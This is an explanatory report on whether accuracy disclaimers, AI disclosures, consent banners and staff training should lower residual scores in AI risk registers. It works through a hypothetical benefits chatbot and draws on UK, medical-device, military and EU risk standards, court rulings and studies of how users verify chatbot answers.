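# Do warnings and disclaimers reduce risk? The evidence for giving them credit in AI risk registers

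## Risk registers, residual scores and the notices they list

A risk register is a table where an organisation records what could go wrong with a project or system. Each row lists one risk, with scores for how likely and how serious it is, the measures against it (the mitigations) and the person responsible for it (the owner). Project managers, banks and government departments have long kept risk registers, and teams that deploy artificial intelligence now do too.

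A team usually scores a risk twice, once before counting mitigations (the inherent risk) and once after (the residual risk). The drop in the score is the credit the team gives its mitigations. This credit can matter a lot, because decision-makers compare the residual score with the level of risk their organisation is willing to accept.

Risk registers for AI systems often include a piece of text among the mitigations, such as a line under the answer box warning that the AI can make mistakes, a banner to accept before the first question, a label on a generated image or a page of instructions for staff. "Notice" here means any text of this kind. Notices cost little, and a team can add one in an afternoon. But a notice does not change the AI system, so it deserves credit for reducing risk only if people read it and behave differently as a result, and only observation can show how many do.

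### The anatomy of an entry

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the International Organization for Standardization's loose definition of a register: a "record of information about identified risks". The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is much more specific and makes a convenient model. It comes with a workbook that serves as the register, but a team may keep using its existing register if people can see and update the "risks, mitigations, and owners" in it.

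Filling in a row starts with describing the risk. *The Orange Book*, the UK government's general guidance on managing risk, splits a risk into a cause, an event and a consequence, and treats entering only the consequence as a mistake. For a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, "Claimants lose money" would be a poor entry. A better one would be "The language model misreads the guidance (cause), a claimant acts on the wrong answer (event), and the claimant loses money (consequence)." This split helps in judging mitigations, because a measure may affect only one of the three parts.

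The next step is to rate likelihood on a scale from 1 to 5. The toolkit has a probability band for each level. This report adds the midpoints in the last column for the arithmetic further on.

| Level | Description | Probability band | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | under 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% | 35% |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% | 65% |
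| 5 | Almost certain | over 80% | 90% |

AI projects have little history to draw on, so the toolkit recommends that teams base this number on a combination of records of past errors and outages, tests of the model's accuracy, specialists' judgement, and user trials before launch.

Impact also runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with separate criteria for the business, its staff, its service users and its reputation. For service users, the criteria for level 4 ("major") include costs to citizens of £20,000 to £100,000, delays of 8 to 24 hours in accessing the service, and a 4% to 8% rise in complaints. Where a risk has several possible outcomes, the team may weight them or take the highest. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact, so it ranges from 1 to 25. NIST calls the same product exposure.

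Then the team lists its mitigations and scores the risk again. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after controls or countermeasures. No formula determines how many levels a given mitigation takes off the score, so somebody has to judge that, say, a 4 has become a 3. *The Orange Book* cautions that even carefully designed internal control "might not produce the intended or expected outcomes". It also says that a team that chooses a treatment should write down the benefit it expects and the measures it will use to monitor performance. A register that showed only two scores and a line of text between them would leave out both the expected benefit and the measures.

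### Four kinds of notice

GOV.UK Chat is the UK government's chatbot, run by the Government Digital Service (GDS), and it uses guidance on the GOV.UK website to answer questions. It provides real examples of the wording used in three of the four kinds of notice that matter here.

An accuracy disclaimer tells users that an AI system's answers may be wrong and should be checked. The help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says, under the heading "Double-check your answers", that "AI tools can sometimes make mistakes."

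An AI disclosure informs people that AI made a piece of content or that they are talking to an AI. For example, the chatbot's terms and conditions, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), include the disclosure that the service "uses artificial intelligence (AI) to generate answers". Such a disclosure need not mention errors, which leaves readers to realise for themselves that AI output is worth checking.

A consent banner asks the user to accept terms or the use of their data before continuing. The GOV.UK Chat terms, for example, open with "You must agree to these to use GOV.UK Chat" and later include "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." A user can therefore accept a disclosure, a disclaimer and an assignment of responsibility all at once, and a team could enter that acceptance in a register as any of the three.

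The fourth kind is instructions or training for staff who review AI output. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests that end users, who include an organisation's own employees, should be "properly trained to interpret the AI solution output and detect errors". An employer can give staff time to check output and find out whether they do, but it can't do the same with members of the public.

Lists of AI mitigations include many measures that work by informing people. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, gathered 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and put 171 of them (21%) under transparency and accountability. That category is broader than notices to users, since it also covers reports to regulators and the public; 44 of the 171 concern the disclosure of risks. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact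 of a risk", but they did not evaluate whether the measures work, and they note that many do not specify which risks they are meant to address. A team that copies a mitigation from such a list therefore still does not know how much to subtract from the risk score.

### A benefits chatbot and its two scores

Public bodies do list notices as mitigations. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, lists both testing and notices under "Risk of Inaccurate Responses". The GDS team tested the answers, by automated and manual methods, and revised the system to make it more accurate. The team also acted to make all users aware that answers may be inaccurate, and gives them links to the source pages and a reminder to check. The record names the Director of Products and Services as senior responsible owner. It has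 no scores, so a reader cannot tell how much credit the reminder received and how much the testing received.

The risk already exists. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 users asked the service over 15,000 questions after its soft launch in March 2026, and that benefits were among the subjects most in demand.

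In a hypothetical example, a benefits office launches its own chatbot. The scores are also invented, but the scoring follows the toolkit.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot gives a wrong answer about entitlement; a claimant acts on it and loses money |
| Inherent likelihood | 4 |
| Inherent impact | 4 |
| Inherent score | 16 |
| Mitigation | A notice under each answer: "answers may be wrong, please check" |
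| Residual likelihood | 2 |
| Residual impact | 4 |
| Residual score | 8 |
| Owner | Head of the benefits service |

The impact score of 4 follows the rule in *The Orange Book* of rating the worst credible case. A claimant who reads, wrongly, that they do not qualify and makes no claim for several years could lose more than £20,000. The team rightly leaves the impact score unchanged on the second pass, because a claimant who overlooks the notice loses just as much as before. It credits the notice only with reducing the likelihood. Few people reading the register would question this row, even though the toolkit itself classes user warnings of this kind as transferring a risk rather than limiting it.

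### The effect size behind the lower score

The bands imply a percentage reduction, though nobody on the team wrote one down. The midpoint of level 4 is 65% and the midpoint of level 2 is 12.5%, so by lowering the score from 4 to 2 the team claimed a cut of about 81%. Medical and safety researchers would call this a relative risk of 0.19, which is the rate of the bad outcome with the mitigation divided by the rate without it. A relative risk of 1 would mean no effect. If the team had lowered the score by only one level, to a midpoint of 35%, it would have claimed a cut of about 46%, or a relative risk of 0.54.

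Midpoints are a convention, and the team may have had a smaller reduction in mind, but a drop from level 4 to level 2 still means a cut of at least 60% (from 50% to 20%). The largest possible cut is about 94% (from 80% to nearly 5%). A drop of one level has no such minimum, because a risk can change level by moving from just above 50% to just below it.

The scores understate the reduction claimed for a warning, because the likelihood levels are numbered evenly but the probabilities behind them are not evenly spaced. A drop from 16 to 8 looks like a halving, which a manager might well find plausible for a clear warning. Using the midpoint of each level, moving down one level cuts the probability by 28% from level 5, 46% from level 4, 64% from level 3 and 80% from level 2. Taking "one point off for the warning" therefore means claiming a larger proportional reduction the lower the starting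 level.

It is also unclear what the 65% is a percentage of, because the toolkit's bands have no time period or unit. In *The Orange Book*, likelihood may be a probability or a frequency over a given period. One natural reading is that 65 of every 100 claimants who receive a wrong answer act on it. On that reading, the notice has to reduce the 65 to 12 or 13, and the 81% is the share of harmful cases it prevents.

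The team might instead mean the chance that at least one claimant suffers a major loss in a year. If such cases arise independently, at an average of *m* a year, that chance is 1 − e^(−*m*). A chance of 65% corresponds to an average of about 1.05 cases a year, and a chance of 12.5% to about 0.13. On this reading, the notice has to prevent about 87% of cases, and even for the one-level drop it has to prevent 59%. The earlier figures of 81% and 46% are therefore more lenient, and fairer to compare with experimental results.

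GDS has published test results on its chatbot warnings, but they are not enough to show that warnings reduce risk. In the blog post *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the designers say they tried a short warning on the start page and then a separate page headed "before you start", but "neither were effective enough". Some users believed that answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake. The designers then moved the warnings into a series of timed messages inside the chat, ending in a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these and other changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot's answers can contain inaccurate information. The designers say this was much higher than in earlier testing, though they had worded the question slightly differently then.

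That figure is very close to 81%, and a busy team could easily confuse the two. The 80% is the share of people who understood a general fact about the chatbot, while the 81% is the share of people who would have acted on a wrong answer but did not because of the notice. A claimant can know that chatbots make mistakes and still follow the answer on the screen, particularly if it is fluent and the official page is long. To defend its residual score of 8, the team would need evidence that notices change what people do. Has a notice of any of the four kinds been shown to cut harmful reliance by about 81%, or even by 46%?

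## Reducing a risk, transferring it and disclosing it

A team needs to decide what kind of help it is claiming for a notice before it asks how much the notice helps. A notice can reduce a risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. It can transfer a risk by moving the loss, or the responsibility for it, to the user. Or it can disclose a risk by telling people what danger remains after the organisation has done what it can. One line under a chatbot's answer may do all three, but only reduction means that fewer claimants lose money or that they lose less.

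### The same loss under each effect

Some invented figures show how much these effects differ. Suppose that 100 claimants receive a wrong answer from the benefits chatbot, that anyone who acts on it loses £20,000, and that the office compensates claimants for half their losses. Without a notice, 65 of them (the midpoint of likelihood level 4) act on the answer, so the total loss is £1.3 million.

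| Effect of the notice | Claimants who act on the answer | Total loss | Claimants bear | The office bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | £1,300,000 | £650,000 | £650,000 |
| Reduction, as the register claims | 12.5 | £250,000 | £125,000 | £125,000 |
| Transfer only | 65 | £1,300,000 | £1,300,000 | £0 |
| Disclosure only | 65 | £1,300,000 | £650,000 | £650,000 |

Let *p* be the probability that a claimant acts on a wrong answer, *L* the loss if they do, and *s* the share of that loss that the office pays. The expected loss per wrong answer is *pL*, and the office's part of it is *spL*. Reduction lowers *p* or *L*, while transfer lowers only *s*. Disclosure by itself changes none of them, but if a notice leads some claimants not to act on wrong answers, *p* falls and the notice has also reduced the risk.

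The last column of the table shows why people confuse transfer with reduction. If the office looks only at its own costs, a notice that defeats every compensation claim looks better than one that prevents four-fifths of the harm. The UK toolkit helps prevent this confusion with separate impact criteria for the business and for service users. A successful transfer could justify a lower business score, but the service-user score should stay the same, because claimants lose at least as much as before.

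The wording of a notice gives some indication of which effect to expect. The GOV.UK Chat terms transfer risk by making users responsible for checking answers. "Answers may be wrong" discloses the risk. "Before you decide not to claim, check the savings limit on the linked page" gives a claimant a specific step to take at a specific time, so it could reduce the likelihood of harm. If the rules allowed backdated claims, "Tell us within a month if you think we gave you a wrong answer" could reduce the severity, because it might save a claimant most of the money. The benefits office's own notice, "answers may be wrong, please check", discloses the risk but adds only a vague instruction, so claimants have to work out what to check and where.

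### Transference and limitation in the UK toolkit

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has four categories of risk treatment. Avoidance means preventing any exposure to the risk, and limitation means acting to keep the risk within an acceptable range. Transference means shifting some or all of the liability and responsibility to "the third-parties best placed to manage it". Acceptance means acknowledging the risk and doing nothing more about it. Appendix 4 suggests treatments for common AI risks and puts each treatment into a category. Three of the suggested treatments depend on users to catch errors.

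| Risk | Suggested treatment | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy or performance | Make users aware of the system's limitations, that they use its outputs at their own risk, and that they are responsible for verifying them | Transference |
| Hallucinations and misinformation | Establish policies that users should check AI-generated content for accuracy | Transference |
| Poor accuracy or performance | Set proficiency standards for users, and train them to interpret the output and detect errors | Limitation |

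The toolkit does not explain why it treats training differently, but a sensible reason is that training can change what people are able to do. A caseworker who has practised on examples of misread savings rules is more likely to spot the next one, whereas a sentence that makes claimants responsible for verifying an answer does not improve their ability to verify it.

Transference is also a poor fit for the benefits chatbot under the toolkit's definition. The guidance recommends it where someone outside the organisation has better expertise or resources for dealing with the risk, as an insurer or a specialist supplier might. Claimants usually ask a chatbot about entitlement because they do not know the rules, and the people who do know them work for the benefits office.

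The category depends on both the measure and the risk. Elsewhere in the appendix, under the risk of poor transparency, the toolkit suggests policies for publicly disclosing the use of AI and classes them as limitation. This is consistent, because disclosure directly reduces the risk that people do not know they are dealing with AI. A team could therefore credit the same notice in the transparency row of its register but not in the row about wrong answers.

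However, the guidance has no rule for how each category affects a risk's score. A team can correctly label its notice as transference and still enter a lower likelihood in the next column. Other fields have argued for much longer about whether a notice justifies a lower likelihood.

### Instructions and disclosures for medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it requires manufacturers to consider their options for reducing risk in a fixed order. They should first try to make the design inherently safe, for instance by making high-voltage parts impossible to touch. Where they can't do that, they add protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training, comes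 last.

*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, convener of the international working group on the standard, distinguishes information for safety from the disclosure of residual risk. Information for safety is "instructive" and tells users which actions to take or avoid to prevent a particular hazardous situation. Disclosure is "descriptive" and tells them about risks that come with using the device at all, such as reddened skin after radiation therapy. Of the two, only information for safety counts as a risk control.

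Manufacturers have found it difficult to apply the distinction between information for safety and disclosure. ISO (2013) published guidance on this distinction and four other areas of the standard because, it said, manufacturers had struggled to put some clauses into practice. The current guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers the distinction in a separate annex.

For several years the European edition of the standard went further and ruled out any credit for user information. The edition that appeared in Britain as BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012) contained an annex listing points where the international standard departed from the EU's Medical Devices Directive. (BSI is the British Standards Institution.) The seventh point concerned user information, and the argument had three steps:

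1. The standard counts information for safety as a control, and defines residual risk as whatever remains after the controls.
2. The directive tells manufacturers to inform users of the residual risks. If the information is about the residual risk, it can't also be one of the things that produced it.
3. Manufacturers therefore "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given" to users.

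The annex's strict conclusion rests entirely on the wording of a directive. The annex cites no evidence on whether users read or follow instructions, so a sceptic about AI disclaimers could not use it to support a general claim that notices fail to work.

The rule also lapsed when the wording changed. A later European edition of the standard replaced the 2012 one in December 2019 and adopted the new international text without modification, as its Slovak publication records (ÚNMS SR's *Medical devices* (2020)). The directive stayed in force until May 2021, when the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, replaced it. *Risk Management for MDR*, a guide from the consultancy NAMSA, compares the two legal texts. The directive's list of measures ended with informing users of the residual risks. The regulation's list ends with providing "information for safety" and, where appropriate, training,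 and a separate sentence requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks. NAMSA concludes that manufacturers may now credit information for safety with reducing a risk, though they still cannot credit the disclosure of residual risks.

BSI, which also audits manufacturers, took nearly the same position when a webinar attendee challenged it for having "consistently stated" that user information cannot reduce risk. Replying in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), BSI accepted that information on safe use may lower the probability of a risk, such as one caused by users' mistakes. It said manufacturers should claim this "with caution" and justify it, and that information may not be enough as the only control. On disclosure, however, it wrote that "residual risk cannot be reduced by warnings on labels."

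The word "warning" is somewhat confusing here because van Vroonhoven and the regulation both list warnings under information for safety, while BSI uses the word for disclosures. The distinction depends on whether the text gives instructions for avoiding a specific hazardous situation, such as "Do not reuse" on a single-use device. "Answers may be wrong" doesn't qualify because it includes no such instructions.

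Even a proper instruction does not earn credit just by being printed. Van Vroonhoven explains that the manufacturer must verify that each control is in place and, separately, that it is effective. The manufacturer must also check that the control creates no new risks. A chatbot notice, for example, could lead claimants to ignore correct answers too.

In a forum thread (which includes Vincins, 2023, in *ISO 14971:2019*), regulatory specialists discussed how a manufacturer would verify a label. One of them, Dan O'Leary, took the test from a related standard on usability: users should be able to perceive and understand the information, and it should support correct use of the device. The methods O'Leary described include using a label from a published standard and trying the label on a sample of users. For a chatbot notice, correct use would mean that people checked an answer and did not act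 on it if it was wrong. The GOV.UK Chat team's comprehension figure does not measure this.

The standard also allows manufacturers to split the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it then leads to harm. For the benefits chatbot, the hazardous situation is a claimant reading a wrong answer. A notice under the answer appears only once that has happened, so it can affect only the second probability. Better testing of the model would lower the first. If a register gives both measures a single residual score, readers can't tell which one reduced the risk.

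### Signs and training in military and chemical safety

The US Department of Defense has a similar order of preference in *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard for the safety of weapons and other systems. It issued the standard in May 2012 and, according to slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association, reissued it with changes in September 2023. Under the standard, engineers should eliminate a hazard through design if they can. If they can't, they should change the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered safety features, then add warning devices such as alarms. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

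The standard limits how far engineers may rely on that bottom level. For catastrophic or critical hazards, relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment as the only way of reducing risk "should be avoided", according to the text reproduced in *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a page on AcqNotes, a reference site about US defence procurement. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, which also draws on an Air Force handbook from 2000, gives a stricter rule. No "warning, caution, or another form of written advisory" may be the only measure for the two most severe categories of hazard unless the project obtains a specific waiver. The page lists human error as a weakness of procedures, training and warning signals, and the departure of trained people as a further weakness of procedures and training.

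The severity categories in the military standard cover deaths, serious injuries and very large financial losses, so one claimant's missing £20,000 would not trigger the restriction. But the reasoning is not specific to weapons. The benefits office rated its risk as "major" and then listed a written advisory as the only measure against it, which is the arrangement that engineers should avoid under the standard for hazards at the top of their scale. The standard includes signs and training in its list of ways to reduce risk, but restricts how much may depend on them.

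Chemical engineers are stricter about which safeguards get credit. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something begins to go wrong, such as a cooling pump failing, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. A safeguard counts only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer, which means that it can prevent the accident without help from other safeguards, does not depend on whatever started the problem, and can be audited.

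The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published the standard handbook on the method in 2001. The handbook lists signs and training among the safeguards that do not normally qualify as layers. It excludes signs because people may misunderstand, overlook or ignore them. Signs and training can still matter indirectly. If an operator has a defined response to an alarm, that response may qualify as a layer, and an analyst may consider the operator's training when estimating how often the response fails.

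This approach is useful for AI notices because the assessor credits the action and judges whether the notice makes it more reliable. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office reviews every chatbot answer about entitlement before a claimant sees it. That review could qualify as a safeguard, and instructions to the caseworker could improve it. The notice to claimants would fail on independence as well as reliability, because the person meant to catch the error is the one about to act on it. The linked guidance may not be independent either, because if the model misread a badly written paragraph, a claimant who follows the link may misread it too.

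### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

European AI law has adopted much of this thinking. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process, and its order of measures closely resembles the one for medical devices. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as that is technically feasible. Where they cannot eliminate a risk, they must add suitable mitigation and control measures. They must then provide information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must also test their systems to identify the most appropriate measures.

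The information required by Article 9 goes to deployers, the organisations that use the system. It consists largely of instructions on matters such as the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the human oversight it needs, and is mostly not the kind of text that appears under a chatbot's answer. A benefits office that bought a chatbot would receive this information from the supplier. Telling members of the public that they are talking to an AI is a separate duty under Article 50. A provider could not satisfy Article 9 by adding a disclaimer for the public and leaving a feasible design fix undone.

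The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to its listed high-risk uses, including deciding whether someone is eligible for public benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider should take the date from the current consolidated text rather than older guidance. The Act does not bind a British office serving people in Britain, and a chatbot that only explains the rules might not count as high-risk even in the EU. Such an office could still reasonably follow the Act's order of measures.

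### What disclaimers have done in court

A disclaimer can have a legal effect without changing behaviour, and the courts have not treated AI disclaimers uniformly. The case closest to the benefits example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have read it. The airline also argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected that argument and held the company responsible (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*). The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one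 part of the website was accurate and another was not, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The decision did not depend on a disclaimer under the answer, so it does not settle whether one would have protected the airline. It does show that a link to the right page is a weak safeguard. Moffatt lost the money despite being able to check the answer, and the tribunal did not regard checking as the customer's job.

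Disclaimers helped the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation and lost. One of the court's reasons was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings that ChatGPT can produce inaccurate information. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence or recoverable damages, so OpenAI did not win on its disclaimers alone.

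*Walters* does not show that the warnings worked. The journalist did not believe the claim and never published it, but he had other documents about the lawsuit and soon established that the story was false. The court had to decide only how a reasonable reader would have understood the output, and it could not have learned from one reader how many people would have believed ChatGPT without the warnings.

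The rulings differ in ways that matter for a register. Moffatt was a customer who lost money by relying on a company's answer about its own policy, whereas Walters was the subject of a false statement that its only known reader disbelieved. A claimant misled about benefits by a government chatbot is much more like Moffatt, although neither decision binds a British court. Blanchard and colleagues, reviewing the position in June 2026, say that disclosure may limit an organisation's liability but the protection "appears limited".

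Responsibility does shift to users when they are professionals. Blanchard and colleagues cite rulings in the United States and Canada, the latest from Oregon in December 2025, against lawyers who filed documents containing false AI-generated citations. The courts treated these as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Such errors have continued. A public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by 14 May 2026. The count has no denominator, so it can't give a failure rate, and some of those involved were not lawyers. But it shows that people with a clear duty to check, and often a lot to lose, do not always do so.

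An organisation can also weaken its own disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the warning usually also markets the system, and that promoting it as reliable or vetted encourages users to treat its output as checked. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission's $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay for claiming in its marketing, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Some people who tested GOV.UK Chat trusted its answers simply because they came from GOV.UK, so a government department may have this problem even if it doesn't advertise.

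For the benefits office, this means recording the legal effect in a separate row. "A claimant acts on a wrong answer and loses money" and "the office has to pay compensation for a wrong answer" are different risks, borne by different people. A lawyer's opinion that the notice would help to defend a claim is good evidence for giving the second risk a lower score, but it is no evidence about the first.

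### The case for counting notices as reduction

A serious objection to this caution is that a clear notice deserves some credit by default. People who know about a danger can often avoid it, and sometimes they are the only ones who can. A manufacturer cannot know which patients have a condition that makes its device unsafe, but a doctor who reads the contraindications can choose another treatment. Even pure disclosure can prevent harm. Van Vroonhoven says its purpose is to let users decide whether to use the device in a particular situation or choose another device, and that decision can spare a patient a harmful treatment.

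Design also cannot fully remove some risks. Radiation therapy can redden the skin however well engineers build the machine, and no developer can promise that a language model will answer every question about benefits correctly. Claimants know things that the chatbot may not, such as a recent change in their savings. On this view, a rule that gives notices no credit ignores the only safeguard available for the errors that remain. It also treats a carefully tested instruction the same as a line of boilerplate, so it gives nobody a reason to write the better one.

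I<br>think

 this argument is right that notices can earn credit, and wrong that they should have it by default. A sign on a high-voltage cabinet marks the dangerous object. An accuracy disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot show a claimant which answer to distrust. If one answer in 20 were wrong, a claimant who followed the notice faithfully would make 19 unnecessary checks for every error found, and would still have to recognise the error on reaching it. The doctor reading a contraindication has a named condition to look for, the training to recognise it and another treatment to offer. Many claimants have no equivalent of any of these.

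The lack of a design fix shows that a safeguard is needed, but not that a notice is an effective one. If nothing else is available and the notice does little, the risk is still high and should be recorded as high in the register. There are also design options other than perfecting the model. Van Vroonhoven notes that a manufacturer facing an unacceptable risk may have to modify the device or restrict its intended use, and must otherwise abandon development. The benefits office could have the chatbot pass questions about individual entitlement to a caseworker instead of answering them. That would cost more than a notice, but it would prevent many of the wrong answers that claimants would otherwise have to catch.

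The duty to verify effectiveness in ISO 14971 already addresses the valid point about incentives. A team that believes its instruction works can test it, and boilerplate would have to pass the same test. The team can show the text to some users and not to others, give both groups a wrong answer under safe conditions, and count how many in each group act on that answer.

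## From a displayed notice to an avoided harm

A test with two groups of claimants would show how much harm a notice prevents, but not why. To learn why, a team has to follow a claimant from when the notice appears to when they act, or don't act, on a wrong answer. The notice can fail at several points in between.

### Six steps

Researchers who study safety labels have long broken warnings down into stages. In the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. According to Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, the receiver's attention must then switch to the warning and stay there, and the receiver must understand and remember it. Beliefs and motivation come next, followed by behaviour. A block at any stage stops the process. The receiver's own characteristics also affect it, as do surroundings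 such as poor lighting or other text on the label.

The model ends with behaviour. That is nearly enough for a label that reads "wear gloves", because the gloves themselves protect the wearer. A notice that reads "please check" leads only to a check, which protects nobody unless it finds the error. Blanchard and colleagues cover this step from behaviour to protection in their review of studies on AI advisors. They distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, since people can check an answer and still miss the mistake.

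For the benefits chatbot, the two accounts combine into six steps:

1. The claimant sees the notice.
2. The claimant understands it.
3. The claimant thinks it applies to this answer, and not just to chatbots in general.
4. The claimant checks the answer.
5. The check finds the error.
6. The claimant acts differently as a result.

The GOV.UK Chat team's figure of just under 80% is for step 2, but most experiments measure step 6. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured skepticism directly. When a notice fails in a study that measures reliance, the researchers often can't tell which step failed.

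People can also skip steps 4 and 5 by rejecting an answer without finding anything wrong with it. A claimant who stops using the chatbot after reading the notice will avoid its wrong answers but also lose its correct ones.

### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose that 60% of claimants see the notice, 80% of those think it applies to their answer, 25% of those check, and 70% of the checks find the error. All four figures are invented. The second one includes understanding the notice, and the example assumes that everyone who finds an error acts on what they found. The share of harmful reliance that the notice prevents is then:

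0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.084, or 8.4%

Without the notice, 65 of every 100 claimants who received a wrong answer would act on it. The notice stops five or six of them, so the likelihood is still about 60%, which is level 4 on the toolkit's scale. The relative risk is about 0.92, whereas the benefits office's register implied 0.19.

The next table shows what would happen if a redesign made one step work perfectly and left the others alone.

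| Step | Invented share | Harmful reliance prevented if the share were 100% | A redesign aimed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the notice | 60% | 14.0% | Show it before the answer, in larger type |
| Thinks it applies | 80% | 10.5% | Name the rules that the chatbot often gets wrong |
| Checks the answer | 25% | 33.6% | Show the official paragraph beside the answer |
| Finds the error | 70% | 12.0% | Tell the claimant which figure to compare |

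A bigger, brighter notice could prevent no more than 14% of the harm here. Making checks easier could prevent much more. This fits the evidence that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, where the more reliable effects came from features that do this, such as source citations. But even if everyone who thought the notice applied went on to check, the reduction in harm would be less than the 46% implied by a one-level drop in the register. To reach 46%, each of the four steps would need to succeed about 82% of the time, and to reach 81%, about 95% of the time.

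The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is a share of the people who completed the step before. The chain must also start with people who would have acted on a wrong answer if there had been no notice. People who read small print may well be those who would have checked anyway, and a team that counted their checks would overstate how much harm the notice prevented.

### Who checks

The share of people who check has the most room to improve in this example, and several studies from 2026 looked at what determines it. People generally say they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 people, mostly young students and frequent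 chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

"Some of the time" could mean one answer in two or one in fifty, so records of behaviour are more useful. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. 82 people consulted sources other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none.

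In this experiment, checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Yazan and colleagues found no evidence that participants were more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. Participants did consult more non-AI sources when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the same belief led them to reject correct answers. This is rather discouraging for notices, because they can't increase checking among people who always check and so have to change the habits of people who seldom or never do.

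The experiment also shows why attempted and successful verification need separate figures. Participants who visited more non-AI pages did not answer more accurately. Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which sources conflict. The chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm it. A claimant with a link to one official page may do better. People who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong.

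Participants probably checked more than people do in ordinary use, because a web search button sat below each question and they earned a little extra for accuracy. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

The two studies differ on whether people who trust chatbots more check them less. Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust were much less likely to consult other sources. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking (a correlation of 0.01), but measured each with a single survey question, which could hide a weak relationship. Yazan and colleagues logged behaviour, which is better evidence of what people do. However, they measured trust after the task, and some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

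The subject of the question also matters. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various indicators of the system's confidence or its sources. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An indicator meant to guide checking could therefore lead some users to check less.

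### Measures of reliance

Most experiments on AI advice have two stages. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision.

The simplest measure is change of answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call it the switch fraction: the number of times people switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they had disagreed with it at first. Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice instead:

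weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a claimant expects £60 a week, the chatbot's figure is £100 and the claimant settles on £90, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

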